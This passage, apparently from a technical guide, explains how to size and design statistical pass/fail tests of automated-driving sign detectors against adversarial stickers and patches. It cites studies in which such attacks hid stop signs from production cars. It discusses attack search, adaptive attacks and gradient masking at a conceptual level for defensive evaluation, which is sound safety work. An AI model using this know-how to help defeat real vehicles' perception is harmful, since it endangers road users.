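A tester who has already run the scenarios can turn the calculation around and ask which true failure rates are compatible with the result. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound p_U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of only α:

Σ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to k.

The lower bound solves the same equation with the sum running from k to n. For a two-sided 95% interval, α is 2.5% at each end. Statistical software can calculate this interval, known as the exact binomial or *Clopper-Pearson* interval. With k = 0, the equation for the upper bound reduces to (1 − p_U)ⁿ = α, the formula for a test without failures.

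Suppose a carmaker can afford 100 track runs. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0% after no failures, 4.7% after one, 6.2% after two and 10.2% after five. The system therefore meets a 5% limit only if it fails at most once, even though two failures would be a measured rate of only 2%. The simpler formula, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured rate, is unsuitable here because 100 runs without a failure give a standard error of zero and so an upper bound of 0%.

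In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) consider a simple success ratio adequate for reaching a verdict on comfort functions but perhaps not on safety goals. They also ask for a confidence statement about untested scenarios.

Published physical attack tests are often too small to support a pass verdict. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a useful demonstration in which paper bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. The undefended classifiers got 6 of 16 cases right, and the defended ones got 12. If the cases were independent, the 95% intervals would overlap, at 15% to 65% and 48% to 93%. But the 16 cases consist of four photographs, taken at distances from 76 cm to 4.58 metres, each read by four different networks. Each network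 was therefore tested on only four photographs of the same sign. Even if a network had read all four correctly, and the photographs had been independent, its true failure rate could have been as high as 53%.

By contrast, sampling error was not the main weakness of the 2023 German audit. The audit used 2,580 images, so its scores in rain and under attack each have a 95% interval of about ±1.6 percentage points. Even if the images were so similar that they carried only as much information as 258 independent ones, the rain interval would widen to ±5 points and its upper end would still be well below the 90% threshold.

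### Sample size for a margin

For the paired test against a margin M, the number of pairs depends on the true drop d and on ψ, the share of pairs in which the two runs give different results:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (ψ − d²) / (M − d)².

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of false acceptance, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. Take a margin of 5 points and a system that truly loses 2. If 3% of scenarios succeed only without the attack and 1% only with it, ψ is 4%, and

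n ≈ 6.18 × (0.04 − 0.0004) / 0.03² ≈ 272 pairs.

The distance between the true drop and the margin has the largest effect on the required number of pairs because the formula squares it. With a true drop of 3 points and 5% of pairs differing, that number rises to about 760. In the earlier example with 400 scenarios, the measured drop was 4 points and 6% of pairs differed. If those were the true values, a test of that size would pass only about one time in five, and 80% power would require about 3,600 pairs.

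The formula assumes that the measured drop follows a bell curve, but only about 11 of the 272 pairs would have differing results, which is too few for that assumption to hold. Tango's stricter bound requires roughly 360 pairs in the same case.

For digital attacks, the tester can check the approximate formula against an exact calculation. If every image that the system misreads unaltered also counts as a failure under attack, no pair can succeed only with the attack. The drop is then the share of images lost to the attack, and the exact plan from the table above applies: 234 pairs with up to six losses. The approximate formula gives 135 pairs. With the simple bound, a test of that size would pass a system with a true drop of exactly 5 points 9% of the time instead of 5%. The formula is good enough for a first estimate, but the tester should check the final number with an exact calculation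 or a simulation.

### Frames, restarts and simulated runs

All these formulas count independent runs, but frames from the same encounter tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this tendency with the correlation ρ between two such frames. It is 0 if knowing one frame's result says nothing about another's, and 1 if all frames of an encounter succeed or fail together. With m frames per encounter, the *design effect* is

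1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. For 50 encounters of 20 frames each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 1,000 frames are worth about 95 independent ones. A tester who treats them as 1,000 gets an interval that is about a third as wide as it should be.

Recording more frames of the same encounters hardly helps. Taking 200 frames from each of the 50 encounters gives 10,000 frames, but these are equivalent to only 99.5 independent ones, and a faster camera cannot raise that number above 50/ρ = 100. Spreading the original 1,000 frames over 100 encounters instead makes them equivalent to about 182.

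The correction requires a value for ρ, which ordinary driving data may underestimate because a sticker is present in every frame. A test without failures can't be used to estimate ρ either, because its results don't vary. It is simpler to score each encounter once as a success or failure, as the earlier analysis of the aircraft warning system also suggests, and use the number of encounters as n.

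Encounters can also be correlated. If a tester prints one patch, sticks it on one sign and drives past it 300 times, the 300 approaches can give a precise failure rate for that patch on that sign, but little information about other patches or signs. The design effect applies again, with the sign as the group and the approaches as its members. For the same reason, Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against splitting images from one recorded scene between the training and test data.

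Counting random restarts of an attack as separate trials also inflates n. If the tester restarts PGD ten times on the same image, the ten results form one trial. The system fails that trial if any restart succeeds, because an attacker would use the best result.

Simulated runs may be independent and still give a misleading estimate of performance on the road. In an illustrative example by Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%, and only a better simulator brings it above 95%. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios then give an interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the near-miss rate in simulation. The road estimate, based on 500 scenarios, still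 has an uncertainty of about ±1.6 points, which more simulated runs cannot reduce.

In simulation, testers can measure rare failures with fewer runs by sampling difficult scenarios more often and giving their failures less weight. If severe glare occurs in 1% of encounters but in 50% of the simulated runs, each failure in glare counts one-fiftieth. The draft ISO/IEC standard mentions another technique, which splits the input space in several stages to find rare failures with fewer samples. Both techniques estimate how often failures occur under random variation, such as changes in the weather or the car's position, so they do not replace the search for a harmful attack.

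### Separate verdicts for different conditions

Separate verdicts for each condition keep a good average from hiding complete failure in one of them, but they require many more runs. If the test covers four kinds of sign in three kinds of light, each of the 12 conditions needs its own 59 runs, or 708 in all.

Requiring the system to pass in all 12 conditions keeps the risk of false acceptance at 5%, as combining a floor with a margin does, but increases the risk of false rejection. A system with a 0.5% failure rate in every condition has a 74% chance of passing each 59-run test but only a 3% chance of passing all 12. For a system with a 2% failure rate to have an 80% chance of passing in all 12 conditions, the test needs roughly 500 runs per condition, or about 6,000 in total.

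If the manufacturer may keep the conditions in which the system passed and drop the rest from the operational design domain, the risk of a wrong pass grows with the number of conditions tested. When the test for each condition has a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable system, a system that is unacceptable in all 12 conditions has up to a 46% chance of passing in at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated risk by the number of conditions. With α = 0.05/12, the required number of runs without a failure rises from 59 to 107 per condition, or 1,284 in total. The extra runs seem justified if the manufacturer can choose the conditions afterwards.

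The number of conditions can quickly become too large to test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that dividing the parameters more finely produces more test cases, while dividing them more coarsely covers less of the possible range. Four values for each of five parameters already give 1,024 conditions, and at 59 runs each the test would take 60,416 runs. Testing only a few points would reduce this number, but it assumes that the scenarios between them turn out similarly. Neurohr and colleagues say that scenario-based testing often relies on this assumption. They doubt that it holds for learned perception, where a minor change in the input can cause a misclassification.

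A compromise is to use a strict limit overall and a looser one in each condition. Showing a failure rate below 10% takes 29 runs without a failure, so 12 conditions need 348 runs. This would very probably catch a system that never recognises stop signs at dusk, but it would not reveal small differences between conditions.

The overall failure rate must then be an average weighted by how often each condition occurs. If dusk provides a third of the runs but only a tenth of the encounters, a plain average gives it too much influence. Zhao and colleagues also show that equal numbers of runs per condition help to find faults in rare conditions. If a fault is confined to one of 12 conditions, equal numbers reveal it more often than random sampling when that condition makes up much less than a twelfth of all encounters, and less often when it makes up much more.

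### Stopping early

Extending a test after it has failed increases the risk of false acceptance. Suppose a manufacturer plans 59 runs and sees one failure. It continues to 93 runs, for which one failure is allowed, sees a second, and continues to 124. Each plan alone has a 5% risk of false acceptance, but a system with a true failure rate of 5% gets three chances and passes about 9% of the time. Further extensions would raise this figure.

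A *sequential test* allows the tester to look at the results after every run by accounting for this in advance. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares a good system with a bad one. Take failure rates of 2% and 5%. After n runs with k failures, the tester calculates how much more likely the results are for the bad system than for the good one:

L = (0.05 / 0.02)ᵏ × (0.95 / 0.98)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

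The system passes as soon as L falls to 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625, and fails as soon as L reaches 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The test continues while L is between these values. These boundaries keep the risk of false acceptance at about 5% and the power at about 80%.

In this example, the system passes after 90 runs with no failures, after 120 with one or after 151 with two. It fails if two failures occur in the first ten runs. The fixed plan needs 234 runs. By Wald's approximation, this plan needs an average of 157 for a system with a 2% failure rate and 82 for one with a 5% failure rate, and it saves the most runs when the system is poor.

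Some tests take many more runs than average, so the plan needs a maximum. If a system fails when it reaches this maximum without a decision, the limit cannot increase the risk of false acceptance. The runs also have to be in random order, because if the tester does all the daylight runs first, the test may end before any dusk runs.

If the manufacturer changes the network after a failure, the test has to start again with fresh scenarios, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Repeated attempts also increase the risk of false acceptance. If the repairs achieve nothing, a system at the limit with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The authority should therefore see every attempt, including those that failed.

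### Using earlier evidence

The calculations so far ignore what the tester knew before the first run. *Bayesian* methods start with a *prior*, a description of how plausible each failure rate seems before the test, and update it with the results. Zhao and colleagues note that this can give sufficient confidence from limited data, but only if the prior properly represents what the assessor knows.

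If all failure rates from 0% to 100% seem equally plausible before testing, the probability that the true rate is below 5% after N runs without a failure is 1 − 0.95ᴺ⁺¹. This reaches 95% after 58 runs, one fewer than without this prior. The tester can also count runs of an earlier version, but the test data do not supply the weight to give them. If the earlier version completed 100 runs without a failure and each counts as one-fifth of a new run, they replace 20 runs, and 38 new ones are enough. If each counts as 0.58 of a new run, the new version passes without any test.

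Conservative Bayesian methods are meant to reduce this freedom. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies one such method to a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The goal is to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 scenarios. In the paper's example, the assessor is 80% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter.

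After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the goal is met is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so the winter scenarios are given a sensibly cautious weight. But most of the confidence comes from the initial belief of 80%. Without a prior, 200 failure-free runs support the same goal at a confidence level of only 18%, so an authority that doubts the 80% has little reason to accept the result.

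Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use similar methods without assuming independent runs. They find that unless an assessor has a certain level of confidence in the system before testing starts, even favourable results eventually reduce that confidence. In some cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few. One plausible explanation is that near-copies of a single easy run would also produce no failures.

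The main objection to using old results is that they may concern a different system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same software version. It says data from earlier versions are probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain how the models work well enough to say what has carried over. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle unchanged in their example and leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that tries to cover updates by using data from operation before a change to support claims about the vehicle after it. That work assumes the change was an improvement.

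That assumption is hard to defend for attacks. Retraining can remove the weakness that an old sticker exploited and create another that nobody has tested for, so results from the old network may not hold for the new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* also describes staged deployment, in which a fleet starts small and grows as safe driving accumulates. Staged deployment, like routine monitoring, works better for ordinary failures than for attacks.

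It seems best to use results from an earlier version to estimate the expected failure rate when planning the test, but to exclude them from the pass/fail decision. An error in that estimate mainly affects the test's power. If the network is unchanged but the conditions are new, a conservative Bayesian analysis could supplement the standard calculation, with both the prior and the result without it recorded.

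### Choosing and documenting the number

The example throughout the procedure below is a system that its manufacturer expects to succeed in 98% of scenarios without an attack and 96% with one.

1. *Define one trial.* For a sign detector, this is normally one approach to one sign, with a rule for what counts as success. Frames and attack restarts are parts of a trial. The plan should also say how many approaches may share a sign or a patch.

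2. *Write down the limits and the reason for each.* The example uses a minimum of 95% without an attack, a floor of 90% under attack and a margin of 5 points. A floor derived from an acceptable level of harm may be much stricter.

3. *Set the risk of false acceptance.* It is 5% here. As with the margin, the authority should have the final say.

4. *Estimate the true performance.* A pilot test with perhaps 50 pairs gives a rough idea of the failure rates and of how often the paired runs differ. The pilot runs do not count towards the verdict. In the example, the manufacturer expects 4% of pairs to differ.

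5. *Choose the power and calculate n for each limit.* For 80% power, the minimum without an attack requires 234 runs with up to six failures, the floor requires 116 with up to six, and the margin requires about 360 pairs with Tango's method. The margin decides, and 360 pairs mean 720 runs.

6. *Check the chance of passing everything.* With 360 pairs, the system has about an 80% chance of meeting the margin and a better chance of meeting each of the other limits, but the chance of meeting all three may be nearer 70%. The tester can simulate the complete test a few thousand times with the expected rates and increase n until the combined chance is high enough.

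7. *Adjust for groups and conditions.* If each patched sign serves for four approaches with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, and 360 pairs become 684. Using a separate sign for each approach may be cheaper. Separate verdicts for different conditions need their own calculation.

8. *Compare the number with the budget.* If the budget covers only 100 pairs, the tester should calculate what they can show and accept a less ambitious claim or a low chance of passing. The limits from step 2 stay as they are.

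9. *Fix the plan before the first run.* The record should contain n, the number of failures allowed, the method for each bound, any stopping rule, the software version and the random procedure that selects the scenarios. It also needs a rule for invalid runs, such as one in which the patch falls off. Without that rule, a tester could declare a failed run invalid after seeing the result.

10. *Report all the results.* The report gives the counts for each condition, the intervals, every invalid run with its reason, and any earlier attempts. A reader who would have chosen a different limit or confidence level can then recalculate the verdict.

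## Which scenarios and attacks must the sample contain?

The tester must still choose which encounters and attacks go into the 360 pairs of runs. The weather, light and speed of each encounter can be drawn at random from those that cars meet, and a confidence interval then also covers encounters outside the sample. But there is no natural population of attacks from which to draw a fair sample, because an attacker looks for whatever works.

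A confidence interval therefore covers only the attacks the tester ran. In the earlier example with 400 scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate was 8%, but a more effective adversarial patch could defeat 30% of the same scenarios without contradicting that bound.

The tester should sample the features of an encounter that vary by chance, such as whether it is raining when a car reaches a sign, and search for the worst case among those the attacker controls, such as which sign to alter and how. Some features, including lighting, can be in either group, depending on the attack. A sticker stays in place for weeks, so cars pass it in the usual mix of light and weather, but an attacker with a projector can wait for dusk. The tester therefore needs the threat model before drawing up the sampling plan.

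### Dividing up the driving conditions

A *stratum* is a group of encounters that the tester samples separately, such as stop signs at dusk. Strata are useful when an attack is likely to work much better in some than in others. For a sign detector, useful strata usually differ in sign type, light, weather and speed.

Distance can matter just as much. Chen and colleagues measured errors separately in four distance ranges. One attack shifted OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car in front by 34 metres when that car was within 20 metres, but by only about 8 metres at each of the three longer ranges. If one-tenth of the frames had come from the nearest range, the overall average shift would have been about 11 metres.

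Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found a similar pattern when they photographed 30 printed patches designed to fool person detectors. They scored detection by average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Average precision rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, and did better in brighter light.

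A car approaching a sign passes through the full range of distances in a single scenario, so that scenario's definition should include distance. When one car follows another, distance is a natural variable for stratifying the sample.

The tester then has to share out the runs. In this invented result, each kind of light got a third of 360 attacked runs.

| Light | Share of encounters in traffic | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
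|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Dusk | 10% | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| Night | 20% | 120 | 6 | 5% |

Counting all runs equally gives a failure rate of 26/360 = 7.2%, which is too high for ordinary traffic because dusk supplied a third of the runs. Weighting each stratum's rate q by its share of encounters W gives

Σ W × q = 0.7 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.7%.

With n runs in a stratum, the standard error is √[Σ W² × q(1 − q)/n], or about 1.0 percentage point here. Allotting the runs in proportion to traffic would have given practically the same standard error, but only 36 runs at dusk. Allotting them in proportion to W × √[q(1 − q)] gives the most precise overall estimate, with 191, 76 and 93 runs and a standard error of 0.9 points. This requires rough failure rates from a pilot test, and the gain in precision is small.

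The right rate to compare with a 90% floor depends on the attacker. The weighted rate is appropriate for a sticker that stays up day and night, and the system meets the floor comfortably. But if an attacker can wait for dusk, the relevant rate is 15%, and the system fails.

Traffic weights never apply to the choice of sign. Stop signs may be a small share of the signs a car passes, but an attacker who wants to cause a crash will target them, so they need their own verdict. Extra runs on them are a form of risk-based testing, which concentrates effort where failures are likely or harmful. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* calls this approach particularly suitable for systems based on machine learning.

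### Random, combinatorial and criticality-based selection

The tester still has to pick scenarios within each stratum. Only some of the common methods for doing this produce results that can support a claim about a failure rate.

| Method | How the tester picks scenarios | Supports a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws encounters as often as they occur | Yes |
| Stratified random | Draws a set number at random in each stratum | Yes, after weighting |
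| Combinatorial | Picks scenarios until every pair of conditions has occurred together | No |
| Criticality-based draw | Rates difficulty in advance and draws hard encounters more often | Yes, after weighting |
| Criticality-based search | Uses each result to look for a harder encounter | No |

Combinatorial selection needs few scenarios. In the earlier example with 1,024 combinations of five conditions, 16 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values, and 64 can include every set of three. This is a good way to find out that the system can't cope with, say, rain at night, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails, because the scenarios are not a random sample. Even if the 16 scenarios were random, 16 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%.

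In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) combine this idea with a search for difficult cases. They measure which combinations of conditions are missing from a set of stop sign images, add images to fill the gaps, and check whether the system's score falls, which would mean that the new images expose weaknesses. They warn that the coverage measure can count unlikely combinations as missing, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so somebody has to filter them out.

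The method is useful for finding faults, but it selects images because they lower the score, so the resulting score is biased. Weighting can correct a deliberately uneven sample only if every encounter had a known, non-zero chance of selection. When a search moves from one failure to the next, those chances are unknown. The tester should therefore keep search results in a separate list of known failures and estimate the failure rate from random draws.

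### Fixing what the attacker may do

The test plan should specify the threat model and attack budget before the first run, in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the search. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example. Its attacker has complete knowledge of the detector but no access to the vehicle. The attacker can print a pattern on a stop sign and tilt, turn, raise or lower the sign, but can't change its octagonal shape. The attack succeeds if the car does not recognise the sign in time to brake and the protection system gives no warning. Conspicuous changes score lower because people would notice and remove them.

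This leaves five quantities to search: the strength of the pattern, the height of the sign and three angles. A test plan should also fix the number of search steps and restarts, and state whether the attacker may design a new pattern for each sign or must use the same pattern on every sign.

It seems reasonable for a pass/fail test to give the attacker full knowledge of the network but allow only physical changes that a real attacker could make. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, design their attacks on public networks and try them on cars whose software they can't inspect. A pass/fail test also has to account for future attackers, who have the lifetime of the car to find an attack and may get hold of a leaked network. The tester has only a few weeks, and full knowledge of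 the network partly makes up for the shorter search.

### Why the attack has to fit the system

Although a fixed collection of attacks conveniently tests every system on the same images, Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that it can't justify confidence in a defence, because an attacker will look for an input outside it. They compared a dummy that never raises an alarm with a protection that cross-checks two detectors and a map. The two received similar scores on some of the altered signs, so a tester who used only those signs could not have told the working protection from the dummy.

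ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, warns that a system must not be able to recognise the test examples and behave differently on them. ETSI still considers a database of attack examples justifiable, because examples made for one network often fool another. Such a database helps testers check that an update has not reintroduced an old weakness, but it is poor evidence that a system should pass.

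An *adaptive attack* targets the particular system, including its defences. Many defences looked strong until somebody tried an adaptive attack on them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, traces this pattern. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, a well-known defence, and Athalye and colleagues then broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran a standard set of four attacks on more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the developers had claimed for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

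Many of these defences suffered from *gradient masking*. A defence can spoil the gradients, the calculations that guide attacks such as PGD, while leaving the network vulnerable to the same harmful changes. The attack then fails to find those changes, and the network looks robust until someone uses a different method.

The same thing happened recently with diffusion purification, which uses a partly random image generator to clean each picture before the network sees it. Talluri reports that 2025 work showed its apparent robustness collapses once the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and samples the randomness often enough. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing patch defences for person detectors. Defences that were complex or random, or that relied on properties shared by all patches, were relatively robust.

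The people designing the attack need access to the whole system, including any filter in front of the network. They should search for attacks that cause the failure the test counts, such as missing a sign throughout an approach rather than in one frame. If the system behaves randomly, they should average over many draws while designing the attack, and Talluri suggests at least 50.

The team also needs practice scenarios for developing a reusable pattern. If it uses the test scenarios to pick the most harmful of ten patterns, luck will make that pattern look more harmful than it is, which is unfair to the manufacturer. Measuring the chosen pattern on fresh scenarios avoids this.

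### Counting the worst result in each scenario

No single attack is the worst for every task. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the multi-step attack did the most damage to distance estimates, but the simpler FGSM did far more damage to the stop sign detector, which then found 61% of the signs instead of 89%. The plan should therefore include several attacks, and testers must then decide how to combine the results.

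An attacker needs only one that works. If the attacker can choose a method for each sign, a scenario should count as failed as soon as any attack in the plan defeats it. Take three attacks that each defeat 5% of 400 scenarios, or 20 scenarios. The combined failure rate depends on how far these sets overlap:

| Overlap | Scenarios defeated by at least one attack | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
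| All three defeat the same 20 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 in common, and 10 more each | 40 | 10% |
| Independent of one another | about 57 | 14.3% |
| No scenario in common | 60 | 15% |

In general, the worst-case failure rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates. The average failure rate over the three attacks is 5% in every row, but with a 90% floor the system passes in the first row and fails in the last two. In the second row, the measured rate is exactly at the limit, so the system also fails once the tester applies a confidence bound.

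The tester can measure the overlap only by running every attack on every scenario. If each attack gets its own third of the scenarios, the result estimates only the average rate. A manufacturer can also lower that average from 5% to 1.5% by adding seven useless attacks to these three, without changing the worst-case rate.

Zheng and colleagues report average and worst-case results for 11 person detectors. The three best defences are almost equal on average (76.5%, 76.1% and 75.9% average precision), but their lowest scores on any detector under any attack are 55.8%, 41.0% and 46.9%. Each of these minimums comes from one attack over a whole set of images, so taking the worst attack for each image could only lower them. Talluri tests the same models against different types of pixel change and finds a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness, though only on small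 photographs of everyday objects.

The scenario remains the unit of the sample, so using three attacks does not triple the number of scenarios, but it does increase the number of runs. Running each of 360 scenarios once without an attack and once under each of three attacks takes 1,440 runs, compared with 720 for a single attack.

On a test track, chance failures can also make ineffective attacks look effective, which usually isn't a problem in digital tests. If the system fails 2% of runs by chance, at least one of three attacked runs will fail 5.9% of the time, even if the attacks do nothing. A single unattacked run fails only 2% of the time, so comparing the two would show a drop in performance that the attacks didn't cause. The tester can remove this bias by also repeating the unattacked run three times and counting the worst result.

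Counting the worst result per scenario may be too strict if the attacker has to print one pattern and use it on every sign. In that case, the appropriate figure is the highest failure rate of any single pattern, which is 5% in the example.

### From research models to production cars

Attack results on one network are a poor guide to results on another. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared general-purpose image classifiers with the small networks that most studies attack. The small networks were considerably easier to fool, and two of the general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, largely resisted the attacks.

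The training data affected the attacks' success as much as the type of network did. Pavlitska and colleagues printed altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. One small network trained on American signs always gave the answer the attacker wanted. Against the same design trained on German signs, an inconspicuous pattern succeeded in 1.7% of cases and a more visible one in 39%.

Another network misread a digital sign with over 99% confidence, but the printed version never caused the error the attacker wanted. The team counted only that error, so the network may still have misread the printed sign in other ways. They also used few signs, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the differences.

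Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, designed each on two public networks, and tested them on four recent production car models from popular brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to test and 30 combinations of attack, network and function. The attack never worked in 28 of these combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

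The other two combinations both targeted the stop sign function of the same car and worked in all three runs. If each function is scored by its worst attack, one in five failed completely, which gives a rate of 20% rather than 6.67%. One of the two successful attacks had a success rate of only 18.9% on other research networks in its original paper, so laboratory results can underestimate the danger to a particular car as well as overestimate it.

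The 28 failed attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues also tested only in sunshine and at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park they used. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The low speed probably helped the cars by giving them more chances to see each sign.

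A memory function partly explained this. Wang and colleagues showed the cars a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute later and kept it there until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the car has ten independent chances to detect it and the attack has a 90% probability of success each time, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach only 35% of the time.

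Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there. A 10% chance of a false detection at each of ten moments gives a 65% chance of at least one false sign, which the car then keeps in memory. The sample needs both kinds of attack, with results reported separately for each.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks to account for the memory function, some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the network. But the designers of those attacks did not know about the memory function. An adaptive attack would try to hide the sign throughout the vehicle's approach, and these results do not show how well that would work.

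### Dividing the work between simulation and test track

Searching for a harmful pattern can take thousands of attempts, which is practical only in simulation. A track test includes the real camera, the printed colours and the rest of the car's software. It therefore makes sense to search in simulation and confirm the results on the track.

Whether this works depends on how well simulated and real results agree. Molina-Markham and colleagues printed three of their simulated stop signs, with a low, an average and a high score, and drove a real vehicle towards them. The scores came out in the same order in both settings, but their values differed, in one case 0.68 in simulation and 0.82 on the vehicle. The team consider this a sign that attacks effective in simulation are likely to work in practice. This is weak evidence, because three scores would come out in the same order by chance one time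 in six. If only the ranking carries over, testers can use simulation to choose which attacks to try on the track, but they can't compare its failure rate with the pass threshold.

A tester can learn more from track tests by running two groups of scenarios. The first is a random selection from the simulated sample, which shows how often simulation and track results disagree and in which direction. The second contains the most harmful cases the search found, since these are the ones an attacker would use. The tester can estimate the failure rate only from the first group. If an attack works in simulation but not on the track, the tester should check the print quality and placement before treating the car as robust. The plan should set the number of reprints in advance.

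### When to stop searching

Besides the number of scenarios, the tester has to decide how long to search for an attack in each. The tester could stop once the tests have exercised enough of the network. *Neuron coverage*, for example, measures how many of the network's units the test inputs have activated. ETSI (2024) describes several such measures but cautions that they are not sufficient for security testing combined with retraining to make a network more robust.

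ETSI instead recommends measuring robustness directly and stopping when the network reaches a goal set before testing. One measure is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Another, CLEVER, estimates the smallest input change that would alter the classification. *Local robustness* means the answer for one input stays the same for every change up to a given size, and *global robustness* extends this to all valid inputs. ETSI lets the tester choose the goal and notes that the Lipschitz constant and global robustness may be infeasible to calculate for large networks. The report covers only the machine-learning component, not its integration into a vehicle.

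A practical rule for the search is to keep doubling the number of steps until the failure rate barely rises. In an invented test of 400 scenarios, the search causes failures in 14 scenarios after 100 steps, 19 after 200, 22 after 400, and 23 after 800. If the plan ends the search when a doubling adds less than half a percentage point, the tester stops at 800 steps with a failure rate of 5.75%, compared with 3.5% at 100 steps.

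A flat curve can also mean that the attack is stuck, as happens with gradient masking. The tester should therefore check that a second, different type of attack levels off in the same way, and that a much larger perturbation defeats the system. If even a patch covering most of the sign has no effect, something is wrong with the search. Once an attack has succeeded in a scenario, the tester can move on to the next one. But stopping the whole search because the score is still above the threshold would guarantee a pass.

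Every search also needs an upper limit, which affects what the result means. Molina-Markham and colleagues stopped after 150 rounds, at about one hour of computation each, without defeating the protection. This is some evidence that the protection is hard to defeat, but trying just three values for each of the five quantities would take 243 rounds, and an attacker could easily rent more computing time. If the number of defeated scenarios is still rising at the limit, the tester should treat the result as inconclusive and extend the search before passing the system.

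### Random changes and mathematical proof

*Probabilistic robustness* avoids the open-ended search by changing the question. It requires that only a small share ρ of all permitted changes lead to an error:

P(the system is wrong on x + δ) ≤ ρ, with δ drawn at random from the permitted changes S.

Robey develops this as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. A larger ρ allows more harmful changes, while ρ = 0 allows effectively none. The earlier sample-size formula applies, so if 299 random changes cause no errors, we can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 1%.

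This requirement is sensible for dirt, wear or a badly aligned camera, but it is much less reassuring about attackers, who search for weaknesses. If exactly 1% of the changes are harmful, an attacker who tries 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding one, and a guided search will usually need fewer attempts. An attack can also easily find harmful changes that are far too rare for random sampling to detect, as the difference between random noise and an optimised attack on OpenPilot showed. After choosing a patch, a tester could still use the method to measure how well the patch works despite small errors in printing and placement.

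*Formal verification* takes the opposite approach and tries to prove that no permitted change can cause an error. When it succeeds for an image, no search is necessary. The share of images with both a correct answer and a proof, called certified accuracy, gives the lower limit that attacks can't provide:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If certified accuracy is above a 90% floor, the system passes for those images whatever the attack. If accuracy under attack is below 90%, it fails. If certified accuracy is below 90% but accuracy under attack is above it, the result is inconclusive. The images are still a sample, so a claim about other images needs a confidence interval, as before.

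The proof covers only changes that somebody has described mathematically. A sticker seen at an angle in low sun is hard to describe this way, though small changes to pixel values are easy. Robey has extended certification to real-world shifts, but the published computing times are for handwritten digits and small photographs, not full camera images. Certified defences against patches also assume a maximum number and size of patches, as Zheng and colleagues note, so a guarantee against one sticker may not hold against two.

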